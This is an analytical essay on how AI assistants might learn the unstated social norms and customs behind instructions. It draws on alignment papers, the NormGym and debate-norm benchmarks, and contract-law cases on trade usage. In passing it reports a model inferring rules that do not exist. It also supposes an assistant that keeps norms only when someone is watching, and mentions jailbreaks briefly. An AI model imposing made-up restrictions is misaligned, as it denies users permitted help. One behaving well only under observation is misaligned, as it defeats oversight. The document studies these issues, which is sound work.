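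According to Leibo and colleagues, a norm exists when sanctioning itself becomes a widespread convention. The scope of a convention is the set of people who reproduce it. Disapproval of litter in parks has generic scope, because it holds across a society and between strangers. One of the co-authors grew up in a family that expected its members to wash their hands whenever they came home, and that convention had narrow scope. In a given context, choosing one action over another is normative if a convention of generic scope encourages that choice or discourages the alternative. Leibo and colleagues use the word "norm" only for the generic kind and explain the expectations of friends and relatives by their particular history together. An assistant has to know about both. If a principal says "Set the table for Sunday", the assistant may be able to place the forks by following the country's customs,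 but it can learn only from the family that an uncle always sits by the door.

Some norms are explicit, meaning that a community can state them in standard words, as in laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, meaning that community members agree about what breaks them but have no agreed way of stating them. A 1982 study of conversational distance found that Japanese people sat farther apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between, yet few people in any of these countries could say what the correct distance is. The two kinds of norm can conflict. The speed limit may be 65 miles per hour on a road where everyone expects drivers to do 75, and a passenger who tells a self-driving car to "just drive normally" has not said which norm it should follow.

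If much of the background of a request consists of implicit norms, no builder could write it out, but Leibo and colleagues do not think anyone has to.

### Telling a machine to behave like a janitor

Amodei and his colleagues also described a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. This looked hard in 2016 because researchers assumed a designer would have to express the difference in a reward function. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already knows that a wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a phone is. The user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such a system fails, they say, it looks more like an actor forgetting a part than a robot that is indifferent to side effects. Their example is jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to drop its usual restrictions.

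This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that builders must write down human values before a machine can tidy a room, but it is weaker evidence that norms alone explain the machine's behavior. A language model learns from text that mixes the customs of janitors with everything else people care about. A human janitor puts the phone aside partly because that is the rule and partly because someone would be upset to lose it, and a model that imitates janitors could be drawing on either reason.

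The instruction also leaves open which janitors the user has in mind. In one building they take lost property to the front desk, and in another they leave it where they found it in case the owner comes back. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, attribute this sort of gap largely to missing information. A model often receives only the words of a request, and cannot tell whether they come from one person in a quiet library or a lively group in a casino. Its makers therefore choose behaviour bland enough for the strictest setting. The paper recommends giving AI systems much more information about where they are and whom they are serving, with strong privacy protections, and letting communities adjust the systems they use.

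### Standards that belong to a role

A role such as janitor comes with standards that apply to whoever fills it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that developers should align an AI system with the standards of its role. They reject the more usual aim of satisfying a user's preferences, partly because preferences change over time, differ between contexts and may be unacceptable.

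Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones these people rate highly. Developers usually call this learning human preferences, but the raters mostly answer narrower questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Someone who hates cooking can still judge which of two recipes is clearer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind" and warn against confusing them with what people want for themselves. Even if most users said they would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted short stories, that would not settle whether it should produce them.

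Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants, or that a preference shown in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It understands that a person's values can matter more than their immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone and might refuse to take part. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat that as a separate task from learning how to help.

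These standards offer much more guidance on how to behave when in doubt than on what somebody meant. An assistant following them would check before ordering flowers for a funeral, but wouldn't learn from them which flowers would offend the mourners. The ideal may also be less neutral than it looks. In families where an aunt is supposed to find her nephew a suitable wife, an aunt who laid out the options without favoring any would be failing in her role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that they can't give a definitive list and that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards.

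### Disagreement that does not go away

Leibo and colleagues (2025) use the term "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually arrive at the same values. If so, negotiating standards would seem unnecessary. Their main example of a proposal that relies on the axiom is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), on which an AI should pursue what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

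They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. Geometers who replaced that postulate obtained different geometries that were just as consistent. They argue that researchers can likewise drop convergence and build an account of AI safety in which people never stop disagreeing. They also doubt that the axiom is true. Some people think a fair division gives everyone the same, while others would divide according to need, effort or social rank. In their view, there is little sign that education or longer discussion removes such differences, and societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures, manners and habits of compromise.

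Leibo and colleagues take support from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who contrasted thick and thin morality in his 1994 book *Thick and Thin*. A thick morality is the detailed morality of a particular community, including its ideas of honour, duty and piety. Thin morality consists of the few principles that seem to hold across communities. Walzer thinks the thick morality comes first, rather than developing as people add local detail to thin principles. Law & Liberty's review of the book, *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, lists objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor among the thin principles, and quotes Walzer's description of the moral minimum as "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities".

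Walzer's best-known example is a march in Prague in 1989, where people carried signs with the words "Truth" and "Justice". He watched from abroad and thought he knew at once what they meant. He wrote that by justice they meant such things as an end to arbitrary arrests. *the dangers of walzer*, a post on a college course blog, complains that he has no right to speak for people everywhere. A spectator could have misread the signs, but few of the marchers are likely to have favoured arbitrary arrest. They could have agreed about that and still disagreed about who should own the factories, and a foreigner would have needed to know a lot about Czechoslovakia to understand that argument.

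The 2024 paper concludes from Walzer's contrast that builders who tried to write down only the morality everyone shares would include parts of their own local morality. People feel the breach of a purely local rule as strongly as the breach of a widely shared one, and cannot easily tell by introspection which of their rules are local.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI a short list of universal principles, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that people share values. Two parents can both care about their children's safety and never agree on how to weigh it against freedom, so the failure of values to converge doesn't show that people have none in common. Yudkowsky's argument about the Outcome Pump doesn't depend on convergence either, since it concerns what one person would need to include in one wish. Walzer himself accepts that some principles recur everywhere.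 Leibo and colleagues leave open whether norms against harming fellow members of a society recur because a society could hardly survive without them. If they do, an assistant that knew only those norms would still know something useful about any principal.

### Harm to people outside the community

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a community's norms may permit its members to harm others. They note that people in some past societies regarded slavery as appropriate, and that a group may condemn theft from its own members while permitting theft from outsiders.

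A principal in such a group might tell an assistant to get some goats for a wedding. The assistant reads the local norms correctly and takes the goats from the next village at night. It has understood the request. The objection therefore applies to the further claim that an assistant guided by local norms will behave acceptably, not to the claim that those norms are enough for working out what a principal means.

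The 2025 paper answers that communities should shape the AI systems they use only within limits set by the wider society, while the company that supplies the underlying model maintains some basic safeguards. Leibo and colleagues deny that their position is relativism or that it allows anything. They regard the widespread condemnation of war crimes, for example, as a rule that people created and defend because it protects coexistence, not as a timeless value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add that a good assistant avoids harming others whoever its user is, and that the people a system affects should have a say in its standards, so the neighbours over the hill would help decide which ways of getting goats are acceptable.

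These answers work if the two villages belong to a larger community that can enforce its rules, or if the neighbours have a say. Enslaved people had no say in the norms that permitted slavery, and for long periods no wider society forbade it. Someone who believes in universal values can reply that the victims' suffering was a reason against slavery even then. But shared values do not automatically protect outsiders. Love for one's own children is about as universal as any value, and people have often taken other families' land and food because of it. To protect outsiders better than local norms do, a universal value would have to extend to strangers, and it is much less clear that nearly everyone holds such a value. People at odds with their own community face a related difficulty.

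### When the norms run out

Norms grow out of what people have already done and objected to, so they may not cover a situation that nobody has faced. Armstrong's AI that must choose between two new AI designs faces such a situation. People who meet something new often seem to rely on what they care about, which suggests that the norms were based on values from the start.

In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues discuss someone who plays a card game for the first time and has no habits to rely on, but can play properly by following rules that another person has just explained. They also mention how quickly mask-wearing became a norm during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a community can evidently produce a norm fast when it needs one.

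Neither case fully answers the objection. The card game is new to the player, but somebody at the table already knows the rules. In countries where few people had worn masks, the first people to put one on could not have been following a local norm. Presumably many of them didn't want to catch the disease or pass it on. An assistant that only followed norms would have advised its principal to go out without a mask until enough other people were wearing one.

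A more ambitious reply is that an assistant can work out what the existing norms are for and extend them to new cases together with the people it serves. It would suggest how a rule might apply and ask for approval before acting. One critic objected that working out the spirit of a rule takes basically the same computations as learning human values, so the two approaches differ in little but name. The critic also doubted that human rules would work without human habits around them. A society of octopuses, for example, could adopt our laws, and even study how we follow them, and still get bad results.

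The critic seems right that an assistant has to understand some of the purposes behind a community's norms, but it may need far fewer of them than Yudkowsky's argument requires. To extend the rules about lost property to a new kind of object, for example, it has to understand why people want their things back, but not how they feel about Bach's music.

Few families have a custom for some requests. For example, a widow with dementia keeps ringing her late husband's mobile phone. Her daughter has kept the number working and has an AI assistant that can imitate his voice from old recordings. The daughter tells the assistant, "Next time Mum rings Dad, deal with it." She might want it to answer as her father, to explain gently that he has died, or just to stop the phone ringing.

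Someone who starts from shared human values would begin by noting that nearly any daughter wants her mother to be safe and unafraid. That rules out bluntly telling the mother every evening that her husband has died, since she will hear it as news each time. It also rules out having "Dad" arrange to meet her at the station, because she might go. But most people also dislike deceiving those they love, and the imitation would both comfort the widow and deceive her. The assistant can't tell from these shared concerns whether comfort or honesty matters more, or how this family would feel about the voice itself, which some families might consider a kindness and others a desecration.

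Someone who starts from norms would look for the nearest customs. Some carers go along with a confused person's belief that a dead husband is alive, and if this family does the same, that favours answering in his voice. But people generally condemn pretending to be someone else on the telephone, and the family's religion may also have rules about the dead. Because these customs point in different directions, the assistant has to ask what each one is for. The rule against impersonation mainly protects people from fraud, and nobody is after the widow's money. The carers' habit is meant to spare people distress, which is the problem here. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on knowing that people care about distress and fraud, and that knowledge comes from the other view.

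Both approaches lead to much the same first step. The assistant can answer in its own voice, say that her husband can't come to the phone, stay on the line until she is calm, and then ask the daughter what she wants it to do next time. If the daughter winces at the recording of the call, or says that her brother would be furious about the voice, the assistant learns something about this family that it could not have learned from any general custom.

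## The case that an assistant needs the ability to learn norms

In the talk *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield told an audience of AI researchers that if she dropped any of them into another human community, in any place or period, they would work out how to behave by watching, without a list of its norms. She thinks AI systems need this general ability, and that it matters more than any values or norms builders could put in beforehand.

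An assistant needs to be able to learn norms partly because nobody could list them all. Wynn, Satija and colleagues point out in *Reading the Room* (2026) that communities classify almost everything people do as acceptable or not, so the freedom to choose one's own books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones. Norms can also shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. Some, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are arbitrary, so an assistant could not derive them even if it understood perfectly what people care about.

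Hadfield gives the example of an image model whose builders have taught it that drawing only white men is bad. If a user asks for a picture of German soldiers in 1943, the model may apply that rule where it makes no sense. A human graphic designer would either know what the client had in mind or ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* cast non-white actors as the American founders. The rule may be good in general, but historians and theatre people judge pictures by different standards, and the designer has to find out which applies.

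Some developers deal with changing norms by training a model's judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic, in its latest constitution for its models, contrasts fixed rules, which cannot anticipate every situation, with judgement, which can adapt to new ones. But a model could not work out by judgement alone that nobody in a particular office sits in the chair by the window. Hadfield has a related objection to training on constitutions. She thinks people use more than principles to predict what a community will accept, because communities settle what a broad phrase like "due process" means through institutions and argument.

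### Classification and punishment

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by Hadfield in dividing normative competence into three abilities: detecting sanctions, tracing them to the conduct that caused them, and adjusting one's own behaviour, including what one sanctions in others. Hadfield and her co-workers also proposed measuring this competence by how close a newcomer comes, on average across many communities, to the performance of someone who knew each community's norms from the start. If people can learn some rules only by breaking them, every newcomer will fall a little short of that standard.

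This definition rests on a theory that Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They ask how self-interested people could come to live by a shared classification of conduct as punishable or not. Their answer is punishment by third parties, where punishment means any sanction. If a man pushes into a queue, the woman behind him may shove him back only to retaliate, but bystanders who tut at him have lost nothing and are enforcing a classification they share. If bystanders reliably punish the same things, even selfish people will avoid doing them, so Hadfield and Weingast concentrate on how people coordinate punishment and expect compliance to follow.

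People need a common source for the labels if they are to punish the same things. In a small band, this can be talk around the fire, if it settles into a pattern members can predict. Larger and more varied groups need a recognised authority, such as elders or a court, to resolve disagreements. It is less clear why anyone punishes strangers even when it leaves them worse off. People may have an innate taste for it, they may expect trouble if they stand by, or they may want to show that they still support the group's way of doing things.

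The theory suggests that a newcomer learns more about what a group requires from seeing what draws disapproval, and whom people consult when they disagree, than from seeing what most people do. Common behaviour is a poor guide because everyone in an office may drink coffee at ten without minding if a colleague doesn't.

Hadfield and her co-workers distinguish competence from compliance. Compliance means following the community's classification even when nobody would punish a breach. An assistant that was merely competent might break a norm whenever it expected to get away with it. They compare what this assistant lacks to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if nobody will blame it.

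### Silly rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if it has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike important rules such as those against harming people. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement*, give the example of rules about what colours to wear to a funeral. The name is a little unfair, since mourners may care intensely about the colour, but a different colour would have served as well.

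Silly rules may still be useful to a group. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, when members lost confidence that others would keep enforcing the important rules, groups that also had silly rules kept more of their members, as long as the silly rules imposed little burden. People rarely witness a theft and its punishment, but they see one another's clothes every day, and each breach of a dress rule shows them whether anyone still responds. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* puts the members' question as "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and other researchers, describes later simulations in which silly rules also helped artificial agents learn to enforce and obey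 norms in general.

Researchers also use silly rules to test whether a model can learn a community's norms on the spot. If a model avoids stealing in an unfamiliar community, it may only be repeating what it learned in training, because nearly every community forbids theft. But if it comes to leave a café by the left-hand door because people there disapprove of using the other doors, it must have learned the rule there, since it cannot have worked it out from concern for others or remembered it from a guidebook.

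### A newcomer in a café

Li and colleagues begin with a new care home worker who has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents and when it is all right to change the television channel. They simplify this problem to a café on a grid. A language model controls the newcomer, who shares the café with five to nine other figures in orange, green or blue shirts. At each step the newcomer moves one square or waits. Its errand has two parts, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

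The café has one of 50 hidden norms. Twelve concern where a figure may go (everyone must leave by the left door, for instance), and 11 concern how or when it may move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Another 16 set the shape of the queue, which might go one step to the right of the counter and then straight back. The remaining 11 govern shared places, for example by giving each shirt colour its own door. Figures can break the norm, but any that do are marked with a red cross for one step. If the newcomer breaks it, it also loses 20 points, twice what it earns for completing either part of the errand. The other figures follow scripts, and one of them ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations.

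The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. After each step it records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The researchers then fix the last guess and run six new episodes, three in the same café and three in an unfamiliar setting such as a bank or a library, each arranged so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both parts of the errand and commits no violation. Without the errand, a newcomer could get a perfect score by standing still. When Li and colleagues trained simple reinforcement-learning programs from scratch on each norm, the programs spent more than half their steps waiting, and their joint success in the café stayed below 13 per cent.

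| | Joint success, same café (%) | Joint success, unfamiliar setting (%) | Errand completed, same café (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| People (best performance on each norm) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller models scored between zero and 3.3 per cent in the café. The large models nearly always managed to run the errand but often broke the norm while doing it. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it completed the errand without breaking the norm more than twice as often, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The models, especially Claude Opus 5, applied what they had learned fairly well in new settings.

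Li and colleagues recruited 50 people to check that the tasks were solvable. Each person attempted two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. The human figure of 88.0 per cent counts only the best performance on each norm. The average participant may have done much worse, so the table does not show that people in general outperform Opus 5 by 33 points.

The models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off before they were fully correct, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norms and getting red crosses. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other figures' violations, and hardly at all after other figures behaved correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a figure from another colour group. Between steps 40 and 96, the other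 figures made 173 such moves without a penalty, but Sol kept its theory until one of its own moves got a red cross. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers set up the models' memory. The text a model carried from step to step flagged its own violations and kept up to five older ones, whereas other figures' red crosses appeared only in the picture of the current step. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes than from others' for that reason alone. The memory setup explains Sol's mistake less well, since other figures visibly broke the supposed rule about three times a step and none of them got a cross for it.

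An assistant that learned norms only from its own mistakes would cause trouble for its principal. A waiter in a first job abroad learns most of the house rules from colleagues, but one who learned only from scoldings would have to offend a customer to learn each rule. When an assistant offends someone, its principal usually suffers the consequences, and the assistant may not find out, because people who feel slighted often just stop calling.

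Claude Opus 5 also tended to infer rules that did not exist, which would make an assistant seem oddly timid to its user. Its final guesses often contained four or more rules, and 43 per cent of the rules it stated had no basis in the norm. In one case it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability directly in a small model, with four billion parameters, whose joint success rate had been zero. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others of the same types. The best training had the model both choose permitted moves and judge whether other figures' moves broke the norm, and it raised joint success to 13.7 per cent. The model became much better at the exercises themselves, but its guesses barely changed when it watched others. That is discouraging, though one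 small model is weak evidence of what training could do for a large one.

### Copying what nobody requires

Wynn and colleagues put their newcomer, a small language model called Gemma-3 4B, into a debate with two other models. It answers hard multiple-choice questions alongside them and gets more right when it can read their reasoning. The other two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a norm that they never state. Otherwise they reply "No response." The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, opening with the invented word "zorbax", and writing "drendal" in place of "and".

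Memory alone did not help much. Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten debates, but it still rarely followed the norm, even when they used a leading model, Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. They then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. The simplest version edits the message to resemble transcripts of earlier debates, without stating a rule. Other versions first try to state the norm, for instance by comparing accepted messages with refused ones or by guessing what each debater believes. The modules generally helped. The simplest version was the most reliable, and with it the newcomer followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time.

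These rates depend heavily on how hard a norm is to carry out. The newcomer's messages included a required tick symbol 79 per cent of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice, as required, only 6 per cent of the time. With one combination of model and module, messages opened with "gramblix" in 62 per cent of cases where that was the norm, but with "zorbax" in fewer than 2 per cent of cases where that was the norm. The two norms are socially identical, so the scores must partly measure skill at editing text.

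Wynn and colleagues also gave individual debaters habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomer copied these habits, and the versions of it that followed the norm best tended to copy them the most. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module that reasons about the debaters' beliefs identified this norm, but it also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message.

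The researchers then gave copying a downside. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer about the limit, and gave the debaters long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. Even with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers copied less when copying had a downside for them.

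NormGym reports less copying in a similar test. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other figures an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every move. Sol kept its perfect record on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two that forbade a particular door, and in one of these it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

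The models may account for much of the difference. Sol is far stronger than Gemma-3 4B or the models that Wynn and colleagues used as modules, which were Qwen3 8B, GPT-5 Nano and Gemma 4 31B. Li and colleagues also tested only norms that Sol had already mastered. Sol also got clearer feedback, because a red cross marks one move, while "No response" could refer to anything in a message. Wynn and colleagues instructed their simplest module to match the communication patterns in the transcripts, so it could hardly avoid copying habits. The modules instructed to look for an enforced norm still copied habits, but less.

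Wynn and colleagues conclude that current AI systems copy behavior well but cannot identify what a group enforces. Their evidence supports this for the fairly small models in their copying tests. The stronger models in NormGym seem to have some ability to identify what a group enforces, but it is unreliable.

### Norms that have reasons

In both tests the norm stayed the same throughout, and every breach by the newcomer brought the same immediate signal. NormGym's instructions also tell the model what a red cross means. Outside the tests, people often respond to a breach with silence or coolness, or by not inviting someone again, and may never mention the reason. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, the informal rules about enforcing norms differ substantially between societies, and people adjust how they punish after watching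 others. A newcomer may therefore have to learn to recognize a reprimand before learning which actions bring one. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, for example, missed her Inuit hosts' repeated warnings.

Silly rules also take away the help that newcomers usually get from considering a rule's purpose. Köster and colleagues accept that many human norms, and perhaps most, have a function. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) makes the related point that people often design rules for others to interpret in light of the reasons behind them, as a shortcut to what everyone concerned would have agreed on. A driver who sees a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" can tell that it may no longer apply once the emergency is over.

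Someone who understands the reason for a rule needs fewer examples to learn it. In the care home, a newcomer who sees a carer turn down the television beside a sleeping resident can guess there is a rule about noise, because the newcomer knows people dislike being woken. A model shown red crosses for moving on odd-numbered turns has no such reason to go on. A model with a low score in NormGym might therefore manage quite well in a real café. The test is good evidence of how well a model learns from sanctions alone, but that is only part of what a newcomer does.

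Sanctions can also mislead an assistant about what its principal wants. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* draws on research showing that people often follow norms they do not endorse, or accept norms that do not fit their own wants or needs. Suppose a young doctor asks her assistant to turn down an extra night shift, and the assistant has correctly learned that her department disapproves of refusals. That knowledge should help it word the refusal. If it accepted the shift to avoid that disapproval, it would be serving the department instead of the doctor.

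### Whether the ability depends on being human

The people in Hadfield's audience could work out how to behave in an unfamiliar community partly because they already have a lot in common with its members, and an AI may not. So the ability to learn norms might depend on shared human values rather than replace them.

The theory that Hadfield developed with Weingast assumes only that members of a group pursue their own interests and respond to costs, which is why she thinks it can apply to AI systems. Some psychology also suggests that the ability to learn norms has simple beginnings. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains much of children's early enforcement of norms through general processes, some of which other animals share. Familiar behaviour feels pleasant and makes an observer friendlier, and unexpected behaviour has the opposite effect. If this is right, children can begin to enforce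 norms without a special moral sense and without agreeing about what matters.

Even so, a newcomer cannot get everything it needs by watching. For example, it has to care about sanctions. In NormGym, the researchers supply this concern as a penalty of 20 points. In people it comes from feelings such as embarrassment and the wish to belong, and the builders of an assistant would have to find a substitute for those feelings. If they used only a penalty for being caught, the assistant might behave well only when someone is looking.

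A newcomer also needs some idea of what rules are usually about. Suppose a figure in an orange shirt leaves by the bottom door on turn 31 and gets a red cross. The rule might concern doors, shirts, odd-numbered turns or that exact combination. More crosses would exclude some of these possibilities, but never all of them, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants. People narrow the possibilities by expecting rules about doors and queues rather than strange combinations. Even NormGym's arbitrary norms largely fit this expectation, because Li and colleagues based the four types on ways real social rules organise people.

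Expectations like these are much less than the complete human morality that Yudkowsky thinks a safe genie needs. An alien anthropologist could have them without caring about anyone, and a language model may have picked them up from its training text. They may be all that an assistant needs for placing forks or joining a queue. Other lessons require more understanding of people. If the daughter of the widow with dementia winces at the recording of her mother's call, the assistant needs to know something about grief to work out whether it said something wrong or whether she is upset to hear her mother so confused.

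## How law fills the gaps in instructions

For centuries, courts have had to decide what people meant by orders and agreements that left things out. Their judgments are useful evidence about professional norms, partly because a merchant who would lose money under a trade custom will usually dispute in court that it exists. The judgments also show how judges rule when they find no custom, or when one side had never heard of the custom.

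### What an agent may assume

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Section 2.02 allows an agent to do what the principal has stated or implied, plus anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free teaching text, gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house.

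If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, the agent should go by that meaning, however unusual. Otherwise the agent should read the phrase as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. Unlike Christiano's test for intent alignment, this test requires the agent's reading to be reasonable, so the waiter who served the steak in concrete would fail it despite being sincere.

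In another casebook example, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, but the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added a clause sending any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam can't accept that clause for Paul, because no reasonable person would take an order for books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. Adam can work this out without knowing the customs of book dealers. In 2018, a court likewise decided that a tax and estate-planning lawyer couldn't bind a client by signing an arbitration agreement in the client's hospital admission form.

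Custom matters more when a principal sends an agent into an established market. In 1892 the Supreme Court of Alabama repeated the rule that a principal who gives no particular instructions consents to the general customs of that business in that place. A federal court in New York had similarly held in *Baxter v. Leland* (1849) that anyone who wants cargo stowed in an unusual way must say so. English judges limited this rule. According to the handbook *Secretarial practice*, which cites an 1885 case, a principal who doesn't know a market's customs authorises a broker to follow only those that are reasonable and don't change the nature of the contract.

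### Ranking words, past dealings and custom

For sales of goods, American states have enacted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute. Section 1-303, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), covers three kinds of evidence besides the contract's words. A course of performance is how the parties have acted under this contract, if it involves repeated deliveries or payments and one side has accepted the other's without objecting. A course of dealing is how they acted in their earlier transactions. A usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that a party can justifiably expect it to apply this time.

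Courts try to read all of these as consistent with the contract's express terms. Where that would be unreasonable, express terms come first, followed by course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade. Suppose a café has a contract for "a tray of rolls" every morning. Bakers in the town put 24 rolls on a tray, but this baker always sent the café 30 under last year's contract. This year he has been sending 36, and the café has accepted them. Unless the contract gives a number, a tray now means 36 rolls, because what the two businesses do under this contract outranks what they did under the last one and what other bakers do.

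### Fifty per cent that meant 49.5

On 20 March 1930, Roscoe Hurst agreed to sell 350 tons of horse meat scraps to W. J. Lake & Co. for $50 a ton. The contract specified "Minimum 50% protein" and gave Lake a discount of $5 a ton on any scraps that tested below 50 per cent. About 140 tons tested between 49.53 and 49.96 per cent, and Lake took the discount. Hurst sued for the $700, saying that dealers in horse meat scraps treated 49.5 per cent or more as 50 per cent.

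Because the trial court ruled for Lake without hearing evidence, the Oregon Supreme Court had to assume in *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc.* (1932) that the custom existed and that both sides knew of it. The court held that a custom could change the meaning of a plain number. It cited a lumber case in which 2,500 shingles satisfied a contract for 4,000, because the trade counted two packs of a certain size as a thousand. In an English case, a man who sold 19,200 rabbits was paid for 16,000, because local people counted 1,200 rabbits as a thousand.

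Lake argued that the word "minimum" showed that the parties had rejected rounding. The court replied that the custom was about this phrase, and that if the phrase's ordinary wording could override the custom, no trade term could keep its trade meaning. Traders who want the ordinary meaning have to say so. The court quoted an earlier judgment that described traders as "writing on top of a mass of habits or usages". Searle later made a similar point about speakers in general.

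The case then went to trial, and Hurst had to prove the custom. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co.* (1934) records that two experienced traders and Hurst himself testified to the half-point allowance. A chemist added that nobody could measure protein more closely than six-tenths of one per cent. Lake's witnesses disagreed, but its manager had already conceded in a letter that material testing at 49.5 per cent or better counted as 50 per cent material. He insisted that he had written "minimum" to exclude this, but Hurst won again.

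The chemist's evidence suggests a reason for the custom. An outsider who knew how imprecise the tests were might have guessed that dealers allowed some margin, but could not have worked out from general reasoning that the margin was half a point or that it favoured the seller. The manager's letter suggests that Lake may have wanted a strict 50 per cent. The court was deciding what Hurst could fairly expect as well as what Lake wanted, while an assistant interpreting one person's request does not usually have to consider a second party's expectations.

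### A newcomer to the chicken trade

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (1960), a case in the federal trial court in New York, concerned the meaning of the word "chicken". A New York company had sold a Swiss company frozen chicken in two sizes, and the larger birds turned out to be stewing chickens. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

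The buyer claimed that the trade used the word in the narrow sense, but the seller had only just entered the poultry trade. Judge Henry Friendly therefore applied a rule for outsiders from John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence. A trade's usage binds an outsider if he actually knew of it, or if it is so generally known in the community that a court can infer he did. New York precedent made this inference difficult, because the usage had to be long established, notorious, universal and reasonable.

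The buyer's witnesses did not come close to this. One, who bought poultry for Swiss cooperatives, testified that he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler, but he was careful to write "broiler" in his own contracts. Another, an officer of a company that had supplied some of the disputed birds, said the word excluded stewing chickens, yet when the seller asked him for "chickens", he had asked which kind it wanted. A witness for the seller testified that "Chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." Department of Agriculture regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken, and the contract required government-inspected birds.

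Friendly also considered the price. Young birds of the larger size cost between 35 and 37 cents a pound, and the buyer had offered 33, so the seller would have lost money by supplying them, which a company does not normally plan to do. Before the sale, the seller's secretary had also asked the buyer's go-between what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and he had answered "any kind of chickens". A stranger could understand all of this evidence without knowing the customs of the trade.

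Friendly dismissed the claim because the buyer had not met its burden of proving the narrower meaning of "chicken." He did not rule that the word always includes stewing chickens. If the burden had been on the seller, the same evidence might not have been enough for the seller to win.

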